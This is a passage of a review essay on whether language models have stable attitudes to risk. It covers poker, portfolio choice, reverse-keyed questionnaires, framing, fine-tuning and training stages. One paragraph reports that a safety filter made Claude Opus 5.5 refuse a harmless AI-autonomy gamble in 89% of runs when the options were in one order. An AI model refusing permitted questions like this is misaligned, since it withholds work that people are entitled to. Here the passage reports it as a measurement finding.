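At the mixed tables, four models showed no significant change in how often they entered or raised. GPT-5.4, already the boldest, did both more often, and Gemini, already the most cautious, did both less often. This goes beyond repeatability, because these two models stayed at the extremes when their opponents changed.

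Rong and colleagues treat self-play as a way to measure a model's attitude without the influence of opponents. But self-play gives each model different gambles. A raise against five cautious copies of Gemini is more likely to make everyone fold than a raise against five copies of GPT-5.4, so the same cards are worth different amounts at the two tables. The mixed tables are a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini differed more there, which supports the disposition view.

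The main weakness is that poker mixes risk attitude with skill. The prompt included instructions to consider position and pot odds, which compare the chips needed to stay in with the size of the pot. A model that enters many hands may like risk, overrate its cards or correctly expect its opponents to fold. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables and Gemini won 8%, but this doesn't establish whether GPT-5.4 played better, because the outcome measures count hands won and the chips gained in them without subtracting losses. Ratings like those in the triage task would have helped by showing how each model judged its chances.

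The researchers also raised the forced bet at the start of each hand from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still began with 1,000. Claude's participation rate fell by nearly five percentage points with each increase, while Gemini's hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mainly reduced its raises. However, the best strategy in poker depends on how many forced bets a player's chips can cover, so some of these changes may be good play rather than greater caution. Increasing the starting chips in proportion to the forced bet would have better tested whether the size of the stakes affects how the models play.

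Together, the two studies only partly support the idea of a general trait. OpenAI's model took the most risk in poker and in two of Sun and colleagues' three tasks, and was second only to Grok 4 in the third, the drone task. Claude was more cautious than DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen in those three tasks, but it entered more hands than any of them in poker. The studies used different versions of the models, so this inconsistency could come from either the difference in tasks or a model update.

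### Why sampling a token resembles a noisy choice

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, labelled A and B, and made them answer with a single letter and no prior reasoning. They read the scores behind the answers directly for the seven models with downloadable weights, and mostly estimated preferences from repeated answers for the five commercial ones.

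A model gives every token i a score uᵢ, called a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and the other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

Economists have long used the same formula for people, as part of the random utility model. In this model, a person's liking for an option has a fixed part and a random part, so that Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ, and the person takes whichever option has the highest total at that moment. The random parts εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The proof that this gives the softmax formula is short:

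1. Option i wins if εⱼ is less than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ for every other option j.
2. Hold εᵢ fixed and write t for exp(−εᵢ). By the Gumbel formula, the probability that option i beats option j is then exp(−t·exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). Because the draws are independent, the probability that it beats all the others is the product of these terms.
3. To average over the possible values of εᵢ, weight this product by the density of t, which is exp(−t), and integrate over t from zero to infinity. The weight has the same form as the missing term for j = i, so the whole expression becomes exp(−Kt), where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) now includes every option.
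4. The integral of exp(−Kt) is 1/K. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula.

Economists can therefore treat a model's scores as the fixed part of its utilities, and sampling as the noise. They have to infer this fixed part from choices when they study people, but can read it directly from an open model.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any set of scores. A language model completing "The capital of France is" also fits the random utility model, with a high utility for "Paris", and so does one that always favours the letter A. The equivalence therefore does not establish that the scores represent preferences about risk. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this and test separately whether the choices are consistent enough to be called preferences.

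### What the scores show about risk

They assume that a portfolio's value is V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent and R = σ² + μ². The standard deviation σ measures how widely the returns vary. A chooser with β = 0 considers only the expected return, and a positive β means risk aversion.

All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Alibaba's two Qwen models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Differences of this size can change which portfolio a model should prefer. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, should prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, should prefer the riskier one.

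The models also passed some demanding consistency tests. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve preferred it every time, a property called monotonicity. They were also almost perfectly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Eleven models scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on this test, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its results include the lower one.)

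Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before testing monotonicity and transitivity, to remove any preference for a label or position. The near-perfect consistency scores therefore describe an average over two presentations, whereas a model in actual use is given only one.

Position had a large effect when the options were close in value. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o chose the same label almost every time, whereas a model without a position bias should choose A and B equally often. The paper argues that this has no economic consequence because the portfolios are the same. But in its further tests on the seven open models, position also decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 42% of choices where the fitted formula gave the two portfolios equal value.

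Adding an irrelevant option also changed the models' preferences. The researchers introduced a third portfolio that was worse than A and B on both return and risk. Adding it should not affect the odds of choosing A over B. Half of the models scored about 0.5 or lower on an index where 1 means the odds stay the same and 0.5 means they change by a factor of three. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.12, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.92.

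Llama's high score is less impressive than it looks. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 1 on this test, because its odds would never change. Llama's choices depended so weakly on the portfolios that an advantage of ten units of V would make it choose the better one only about 60% of the time. Some models that fail the test may have stronger preferences than those that pass.

Changing the wording gives a more direct test of whether β reflects a disposition. Under two alternative versions of the prompt, β stayed positive for all seven open models, meaning they were still risk-averse, but its size was less stable. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.009 to less than 0.0002 when a compact list replaced full sentences. Ministral was the most risk-averse of the seven under the original wording but fourth under both alternatives. Gemma 4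 seems to have a stable risk attitude in this task, but Llama 3.1 8B does not.

The subject of the task may also explain why every model was risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on thirteen realistic scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral on most of them but strongly risk-averse when managing a pension fund for teachers. The researchers suggest that training data contain specific advice about wise investing. If so, the twelve models may have been following conventional financial advice, and their caution might not extend to other gambles.

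### Attitudes installed by fine-tuning

Another way to study dispositions is to create one. Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference in scores between A and B that a target β would imply, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its own score difference closer to that value.

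With a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, the trained model had a β of 0.000087 on new pairs of portfolios. With a target of 0.0045, it had a β of 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its standard errors neither does, though the differences are small. The results on new pairs show that the model learned a rule rather than a list of answers. But the researchers didn't test whether the trained models were also more or less cautious with coin tosses, medical decisions or poker, so the results don't show a general attitude to risk.

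Training a model to have a particular risk attitude did not make its choices stable in other ways. When Buchanan and Foster trained only on the target β, the score for ignoring an irrelevant option fell from 0.92 to 0.59 for the more risk-averse version and 0.36 for the nearly neutral one. They had to add separate training goals, such as giving identical portfolios equal scores, to raise these scores to 0.80 and 0.95. Part of the initial drop probably reflects the trained models' stronger preferences. Even so, a model whose risk attitude has been measured accurately can still be easily swayed by an option that nobody should want.

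In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, but did not train them to describe themselves. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when asked about their predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the models answered "Risk-seeking". The training therefore changed how the models described themselves as well as what they chose, so they were not just repeating a learned answer.

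The same paper argues that such a model must be using privileged access to its own internal workings. A simpler possibility is that the training makes everything associated with risk more likely, including risky options and the word "risk". Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They repeated the risky-choice training on Google's Gemma 2 9B by adding a very small set of trainable weights to a single layer. When they asked the model questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", all of its answers matched its training. Adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, without changing any weights, had the same effect. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting personas suited to the context rather than gaining unified self-awareness.

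On either explanation, the result shows that a model can have a risk attitude that affects both its choices and its words. But asking an ordinary model about its risk attitude may not reveal it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and giving in to pushback. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Models may accurately describe a strong attitude instilled by recent training and still describe their other tendencies poorly.

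### Whether a stable attitude must be humanlike

The newest models are often the most stable, but their attitudes are usually less humanlike. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a certain amount of 5 to 15 tokens, a made-up currency, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10. GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the certain amount at an average of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure is what one would expect from a risk-neutral chooser who turns down a certain 9 tokens but accepts a certain 10.

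When the researchers reversed the order of the options or changed the answer format, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5, which was more risk-averse, moved by as much as 0.95. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so a larger number means less stability.)

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value, which gives the same result however the question is asked. They doubt that this stability reflects a personality. But a reliable habit of calculating expected value would still count as a disposition, though not one that a typical person has.

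A model's choices can be stable without being risk-neutral. When a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, some models refused the gamble despite its higher expected value, and rewording hardly changed their choices. When a low outcome, such as fewer trips or less revenue, had no stated consequence, rewording changed risk-averse choices much more. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the situation points it to a single rule, whether to maximize or to stay above a threshold.

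*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar division between reasoning models, which came close to maximizing expected payoff, and conversational models, which depended more on context and sometimes made more humanlike errors. None of the models was fully humanlike. In these results, the more stable models tend to be less like people, which makes it harder to explain humanlike biases as stable traits.

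A model that reliably chooses by expected value in small gambles may not do so in large ones. In gambles for money, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. For Opus 5, that share rose from about 5% to about 15%. People also tend to become more cautious as real stakes rise. The models may have learned this caution from people, or post-training may have encouraged it.

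A stable level of caution would also leave many of the biases unexplained. The formula that Buchanan and Foster use penalizes unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones, so a model could have a large β and still give losses and equal gains the same weight. General boldness does not predict loss chasing either. The closest evidence comes from poker, where Rong and colleagues started one player with 500 or 100 chips instead of 1,000. Most models then played more cautiously, but the player had not lost the missing chips and so had no losses to win back.

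## The view that wording and answer format produce the pattern

In most experiments on risky choice, researchers ask the model for a letter, a number or a point on a scale, and assume that it chose "B" because of what B offered. According to the third view, this assumption is often wrong. A model that favours the letter B looks bold when B is the gamble and cautious when B is the sure sum, but neither result is evidence of its attitude to risk.

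The best argument for this view comes from how models read and learn. A model receives the payoffs, labels and layout as one string of tokens, and any of them can affect the probability of the next token. Training would tend to correct a habit of answering "B" if it led to wrong answers in arithmetic, but the habit can persist when a model chooses between two reasonable gambles, because neither answer is wrong. If so, format should matter most when the options are close in value, as Buchanan and Foster found for the position of portfolios.

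### How reverse keying separates bias from attitude

Some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, so psychologists mix forward-keyed items, where agreeing indicates more of a trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates less. In a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees only with the first, but someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

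The same method works for lotteries if the risky option is sometimes B (forward-keyed) and sometimes A (reverse-keyed). A respondent who likes risk then picks whichever letter labels the gamble, while one who likes the letter B answers "B" every time.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 chat models, 46 with downloadable weights and ten commercial. The models answered 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had answered. The other 24 concerned risk, and 1,507 people had completed them.

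The researchers describe each answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

In this equation, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait (such as willingness to take risks), and b is the response bias. The keying k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, and ε is random noise. The trait shifts answers in opposite directions on the two kinds of item, while the bias shifts them in the same direction on both.

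Suppose we score "B" as 1 and "A" as 0, so m = 0.5. A model answers "B" in 90% of the problems where B is the gamble and in 70% of those where A is the gamble. Ignoring noise, 0.9 = θ + b and 0.7 = 1 − θ + b, which gives θ = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The model gambles slightly more often than not and strongly favours the letter B. An experimenter who used only forward-keyed problems would report a gambling rate of 90%, and one who used only reverse-keyed problems would report a rate of 30%.

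The method also shows why respondents differ from each other. A respondent's average answer is θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward average have a low reverse average, so the correlation ρ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. When the trait and the bias are independent and there are enough items for the noise to average out,

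ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the bias and the trait across respondents. Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the bias share, the proportion of the systematic differences that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + ρ)/2

On the neuroticism scale, ρ was +0.68 for the models, so the bias share was (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84%. For people, ρ was −0.82, so the share was (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9%. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out lowers the neuroticism share only to about 80%. These percentages come from personality statements, so they don't directly measure the role of bias in gambling.

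### The results for risk

In 15 of the 24 risk instruments, all items are keyed in the same direction, so the same calculation is impossible. Meyer and colleagues instead measured consistency, or how strongly the items in an instrument correlated with each other across models. They first rescored the reverse-keyed items so that a high score always indicated more of the trait. If models differ in their attitudes to risk, a model that gives a risk-seeking answer to one item should do so on the others, whatever the keying.

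The models' answers seemed consistent only on instruments whose keying could make bias look like a trait. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, it fell to about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the consistency of the models' answers at −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. The relationship held in all ten prompting conditions, including some in which the researchers reversed the answer options or read the models' probabilities directly.

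Meyer and colleagues also compared forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers on the nine risk instruments that had both. On an index where zero means no bias, the models averaged 0.51 on risk instruments and 0.30 on personality tests, whereas the average person scored 0.09 overall. They suggest that the training text may contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about risk instruments.

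These results provide limited evidence about gambling because 21 of the 24 risk instruments are questionnaires and three are choice tasks. Of the nine instruments with both keyings, seven are questionnaire scales about impulsiveness and thrill-seeking. The other two are choice tasks, and in one, Decisions from Description, the keying changes whenever the task switches between gains and losses.

This overlap can make a humanlike pattern look like response bias. Suppose B is the risky option in every problem about gains and A is the risky option in every problem about losses. A chooser who prefers the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses, as prospect theory predicts for most odds, would answer "A" every time. The analysis would record a strong bias towards A and no risk attitude. Some of what the analysis counts as response bias in this task may therefore be the pattern that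 the imitation and disposition views try to explain.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to treat questionnaires as substitutes for gambles. The study added vectors to the internal activity of four small open models. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not reliably change choices in either of two gambling tasks. Vectors derived from a model's own choices in one task did change its choices there, but had only 7% as much effect in the other task. A response bias in questionnaires therefore need not carry over to gambles, but the weak transfer between gambling tasks also counts against a single general attitude to risk.

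### Attitudes that the bias share cannot detect

The bias share concerns differences between models, so it cannot detect an attitude that all models have in common. If all 56 models took the safe option 80% of the time and differed only in their bias toward the letter B, the trait variance would be zero and the bias share would be 100%, even though every model would be risk-averse. The consistency measure has the same limitation because it also depends on differences between models.

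This is a serious gap, because the imitation view predicts that models trained on similar human text will share many biases. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of each pair of portfolios and still found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse. Meyer and colleagues therefore have a good argument against ranking models by their scores on unbalanced instruments, but a much weaker argument against the finding that models share risk aversion. On the personality scales, at least, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so response bias was not hiding a strong shared trait.

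Each model's response bias was similar in direction and size within a type of instrument, but less so between questionnaires and tasks. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, which a general tendency to agree with the user would not explain. Even a stable preference for the option labelled B is not a disposition towards risk, because a model with that preference chooses the other gamble when the labels are swapped.

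More capable models tend to have less bias. The commercial models averaged 0.23 on the bias index, compared with 0.48 for the open models. Because the commercial models answered the risk instruments without step-by-step reasoning, 0.23 may overstate the bias of models that work out the payoffs first. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any personality trait.

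Some differences between models remain after response bias is removed. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as emotional intensity and concreteness. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from how particular models rated particular words, after the analysis removed the ratings that models shared and each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on other scales than from other models' deviations. Rating words is very different from choosing between gambles, but the result makes it hard to argue that models differ only in their response biases.

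### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Swapping labels, reversing the order of the options or writing "5 in 10" for "50%" leaves every payoff and probability unchanged, so if a model's choices change as a result, that is evidence against a stable disposition. But a model may reasonably choose differently when the prompt changes the size of the stakes, who receives the money or what happens if it does nothing, because those changes give it new information.

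The effect of gain and loss wording is harder to classify. The wording leaves the outcomes unchanged, but a reliable response to it can itself be a disposition.

Payne provides evidence on a wide range of stories. Each of his written scenarios offers a sure option and two gambles, all with the same expected value, and has a version about gains and a version about losses. The table shows how often the five models together chose either gamble:

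| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship match | 92% | 11% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

The pattern that prospect theory predicts appears in the scenarios about the match, the border dispute and the maritime crisis, almost disappears in those about the merger and the trade route, and reverses in the one about the career change. Payne concludes that the model follows different human habits of judgement in different kinds of story, such as boldness in sport and prudence in business. This explanation combines the imitation view with the view that wording matters, because the wording determines which human habit the model reproduces.

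However, the two versions of a story often differ in their facts. In the loss version of the border dispute, the state will permanently lose the area unless it acts decisively, whereas the gain version has no such warning. In the loss version of the career scenario, the industry has widespread layoffs, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job. The uneven results count against a single tendency to gamble whenever losses threaten, but because the facts differ, they don't show that the models were responding to the wording.

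The French version is a cleaner test, because translation is supposed to preserve the facts. The models gambled equally often in both languages when the story was about losses. When it was about gains, they gambled in 60% of runs in French and 32% in English, so translation reduced the framing effect from about 42 percentage points to 15. Language also affected the risk attitudes that GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, which compared English with Chinese. This sensitivity to language is evidence against a stable disposition, though a defender of imitation could say that a French prompt suggests a French leader to imitate.

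Payne's symbolic version is a poor test of wording alone, because the prompt supplied the linear value function that o3 used. When he told GPT-4o and o3 to pick one option even if all were equally good, both chose the sure option every time. He interprets this as a dislike of variance, but the sure option was always listed first, so a habit of choosing the first option would give the same result. The o3 reasoning he prints supports his interpretation for that model, because the reason given there for breaking the tie is the absence of risk.

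A fixed preference for the first option cannot easily explain the framing effects in the written scenarios, because both versions list the options in the same order. But that preference could change how often a model gambles in either version. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* avoids this problem by presenting both frames in both orders.

### Replacing numbers with words

In everyday life, people more often hear that something is "likely" than that it has an 80% chance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, tested whether five open models kept the same risk attitudes when such words replaced the numbers. They first gave each model 35 pairs of lotteries with numerical odds, asked it to choose from each pair 256 times, and fitted prospect theory to its choices.

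They then estimated what probability each model assigned to 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". Each model chose between a stated chance of winning $100 and, for example, a "likely" chance of winning $100. If a model was indifferent at a stated chance of 65%, the researchers took "likely" to mean 65% for that model. Finally, they replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with the expressions that matched them most closely and fitted the theory again.

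The estimated meanings of the words varied widely between models. People take "likely" to mean about 80%, but the estimates were 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for "unlikely" was 20%, higher than for "likely". No sensible reading of the words puts "unlikely" above "likely", so this is strong evidence that the format was affecting the choices.

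The loss-aversion coefficient λ often changed when words replaced the numbers in both lotteries. The table also shows whether prospect theory fitted the choices well enough to meet the researchers' own standards:

| Model | λ with numbers | λ with words | Acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | words only |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.27 | both |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | numbers only |
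| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 2.53 | words only |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 1.82 | numbers only |

The jump from 0.01 to 4.00 appears to run between the lowest and highest values that the fitting procedure allowed, so neither number is a believable measure of loss aversion. Mistral is the only model with an acceptable fit in both conditions, and its λ was below 1 both times, which is the opposite of loss aversion. The estimates of how quickly extra money loses value were steadier for most models. The experiment therefore shows that these models lack a reliably measurable loss aversion, but not that wording changed it.

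Some of the change may also be reasonable. "Somewhat unlikely" gives less information than "30%", and a chooser who prefers exact odds to vague ones has a reason to decide differently. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by using each model's own interpretation of the words. But they inferred those interpretations from choices between exact and vague odds, so a preference for exact odds would make a word seem to mean a lower probability than the model took it to mean.

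The experiment also lacked reverse keying. The safer lottery was always option K and the riskier one always option U, so a model that favoured the letter K would seem risk-averse. The researchers shuffled the order of the 35 pairs, but this does not remove the bias. They also left up to 15 of the model's earlier answers in the prompt, and a model that had just answered "K" several times might have continued the pattern. The models had to answer without reasoning, because Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of them calculated expected values when allowed to reason. The instability may therefore be limited to answers given without reasoning.

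### Newer models under both kinds of change

Mikaelson and colleagues made both relevant and irrelevant changes to a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They wrote 37 versions of the prompt that kept its content and 31 that added a sentence. They regard the added sentences as irrelevant, but one says that a financial adviser will review the answer, which may be a sensible reason to be more careful.

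With the most variable fifth of the rewordings excluded, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.01 tokens, while Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9. Opus 5's switching point also moved by 1.46 tokens between a prompt that showed all eleven certain amounts together and prompts that showed them one at a time. Wording and format therefore explain almost nothing about how the other three models handle this gamble, but they matter for Opus 5.

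Swapping the order of the options, which should be irrelevant, had a much larger effect on Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about an AI system's autonomy, the model refused to answer in 89% of runs when the gamble came first and in 1% when the sure option came first. A safety filter produced the refusals, so they are weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk. But an experimenter who used only one order and discarded the refusals would have reached a very different view of how often the model answers such questions.

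The relevant changes concerned who would receive the tokens. Gemini switched to the certain amount at 9.50 tokens when playing for itself and at 9.10 when playing for a person. When each token was worth $10 to that person, it switched another 0.67 tokens earlier. Gemini's choices therefore did not change with rewording but became more cautious when a person would receive the tokens, as one would expect from a stable but considerate chooser.

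GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in all these cases. Its habit of calculating expected value may keep it stable under rewording, but the same habit would also make it ignore information that ought to matter. In a sample of its answers that maximised expected value, 93% never discussed the scenario, compared with 35% for the older GPT-4o.

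## Which stage of training produces the biases

On the imitation view, humanlike biases come from pretraining, but post-training could also create, strengthen or remove them. When a developer releases versions of a model from before and after post-training, researchers can give both the same choices and compare their answers.

### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of this kind, suggested that post-training produces the biases. It compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable answers. One test measured the certainty effect, a tendency to favour an outcome because it is certain. The models chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain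 $3,000. The second pair multiplies both chances by four, so anyone who weights payoffs by their actual probabilities should choose the same sum both times. People often take the $4,000 gamble in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second.

The bias score is the share of answers that choose $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share that choose it when it is not. Pretrained GPT-3 scored 0.00, and two tuned successors scored 0.24 and 0.67. Tuning raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29.

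The low pretrained scores may only mean that the models were not following the task. In a related test with consumer products, pretrained GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option on the list, and a model that answers by position cannot show a certainty effect. When the researchers added a few unrelated sample questions to show the format, pretrained Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without samples. Instruction tuning may therefore have revealed a preference for certainty that Mistral already had, by teaching it to answer the question.

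### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two influences with a method they call cross-tuning:

1. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that went with each. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, collects more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.
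2. They trained each model on its own dataset and, separately, on the other model's dataset, which gave four combinations.
3. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set chance features of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models.
4. They measured 32 biases in every model by comparing its answers to paired prompts, one of which contained something that should trigger the bias. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with positive scores in the human direction.
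5. They treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, and checked whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction dataset.

One measure of grouping was the silhouette score. A model's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group. The average score across models is near 1 when the groups are tight and separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction dataset, and 0.014 for random grouping. A clustering algorithm that was not given the models' training history also divided them by pretrained model, with two exceptions.

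This supports pretraining as the larger influence, but 0.104 is a low score. Models that shared a pretrained model were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared a dataset. Most of the variation came from other sources, including the random seeds.

The average over 32 biases also hides large differences between the few that concern risky choice. The table shows their mean scores across the three seeds:

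| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Sunk-cost effect | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The framing effect varied with the pretrained model. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data, and all six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher for it than all six trained on Flan. The sunk-cost effect was too small to be worth tracing to a training stage, since the researchers count scores within 0.088 of zero as no bias.

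Even these two patterns may depend on how the researchers trained the models. To save computation, they adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The results differ for the versions that the original developers trained in full. Among these, T5 scored 0.44 for framing, above OLMo's 0.35, and OLMo showed no loss aversion (−0.02) despite its training on Tulu-2.

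Grouping by pretrained model again fit better (0.096 against 0.014) in a check on six models that other groups had trained in full, three from Llama 2 and three from Mistral. However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result could occur by chance one time in ten.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so a difference in their behavior need not come from the text. The results also may not apply to current models, because OLMo and T5 are small and older, and the experiment swapped only instruction data. It did not test reinforcement learning from human ratings or training on mathematical reasoning, which could change a model's choices much more.

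### How ratings can exaggerate a human tendency

Biases can also enter through training on human ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that when raters' judgments are biased, the reward model, which learns to predict their ratings, learns the bias too, and the final model may then reproduce or amplify it. Pretraining also affects this stage, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences between the starting models narrowed during reward training but did not disappear.

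A standard formula shows how amplification can happen. Developers usually reward highly rated answers but penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The best solution to that trade-off is

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) · exp(r(x)/c)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model picks a sure gain 70% of the time, about as often as people do, and raters slightly prefer that answer, so that its reward is higher by exactly c. The odds of picking it rise from 7:3 to about 6.3:1, and the model now picks it 86% of the time. It has learned a human tendency from text and then exaggerated it.

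Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use this formula to explain why post-training can make a model worse at predicting people. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the pretrained model predicted human decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. On a set of 1,001 choices between lotteries, though, the post-trained model did better in 62 of 90 comparisons.

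The lottery result is some evidence against the idea that pretraining alone makes models resemble human gamblers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves models towards textbook answers, which also describe people's choices fairly well in simple lotteries. They confirmed such a shift for one-round games but did not report one for lotteries, so the post-trained models may just have understood the question better.

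### Reasoning models and conversational models

The largest difference between models in simple gambles seems to come from another part of post-training. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
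| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same sums were losses. The researchers varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they requested and the way they presented the odds, for a total of 324 questions per model.

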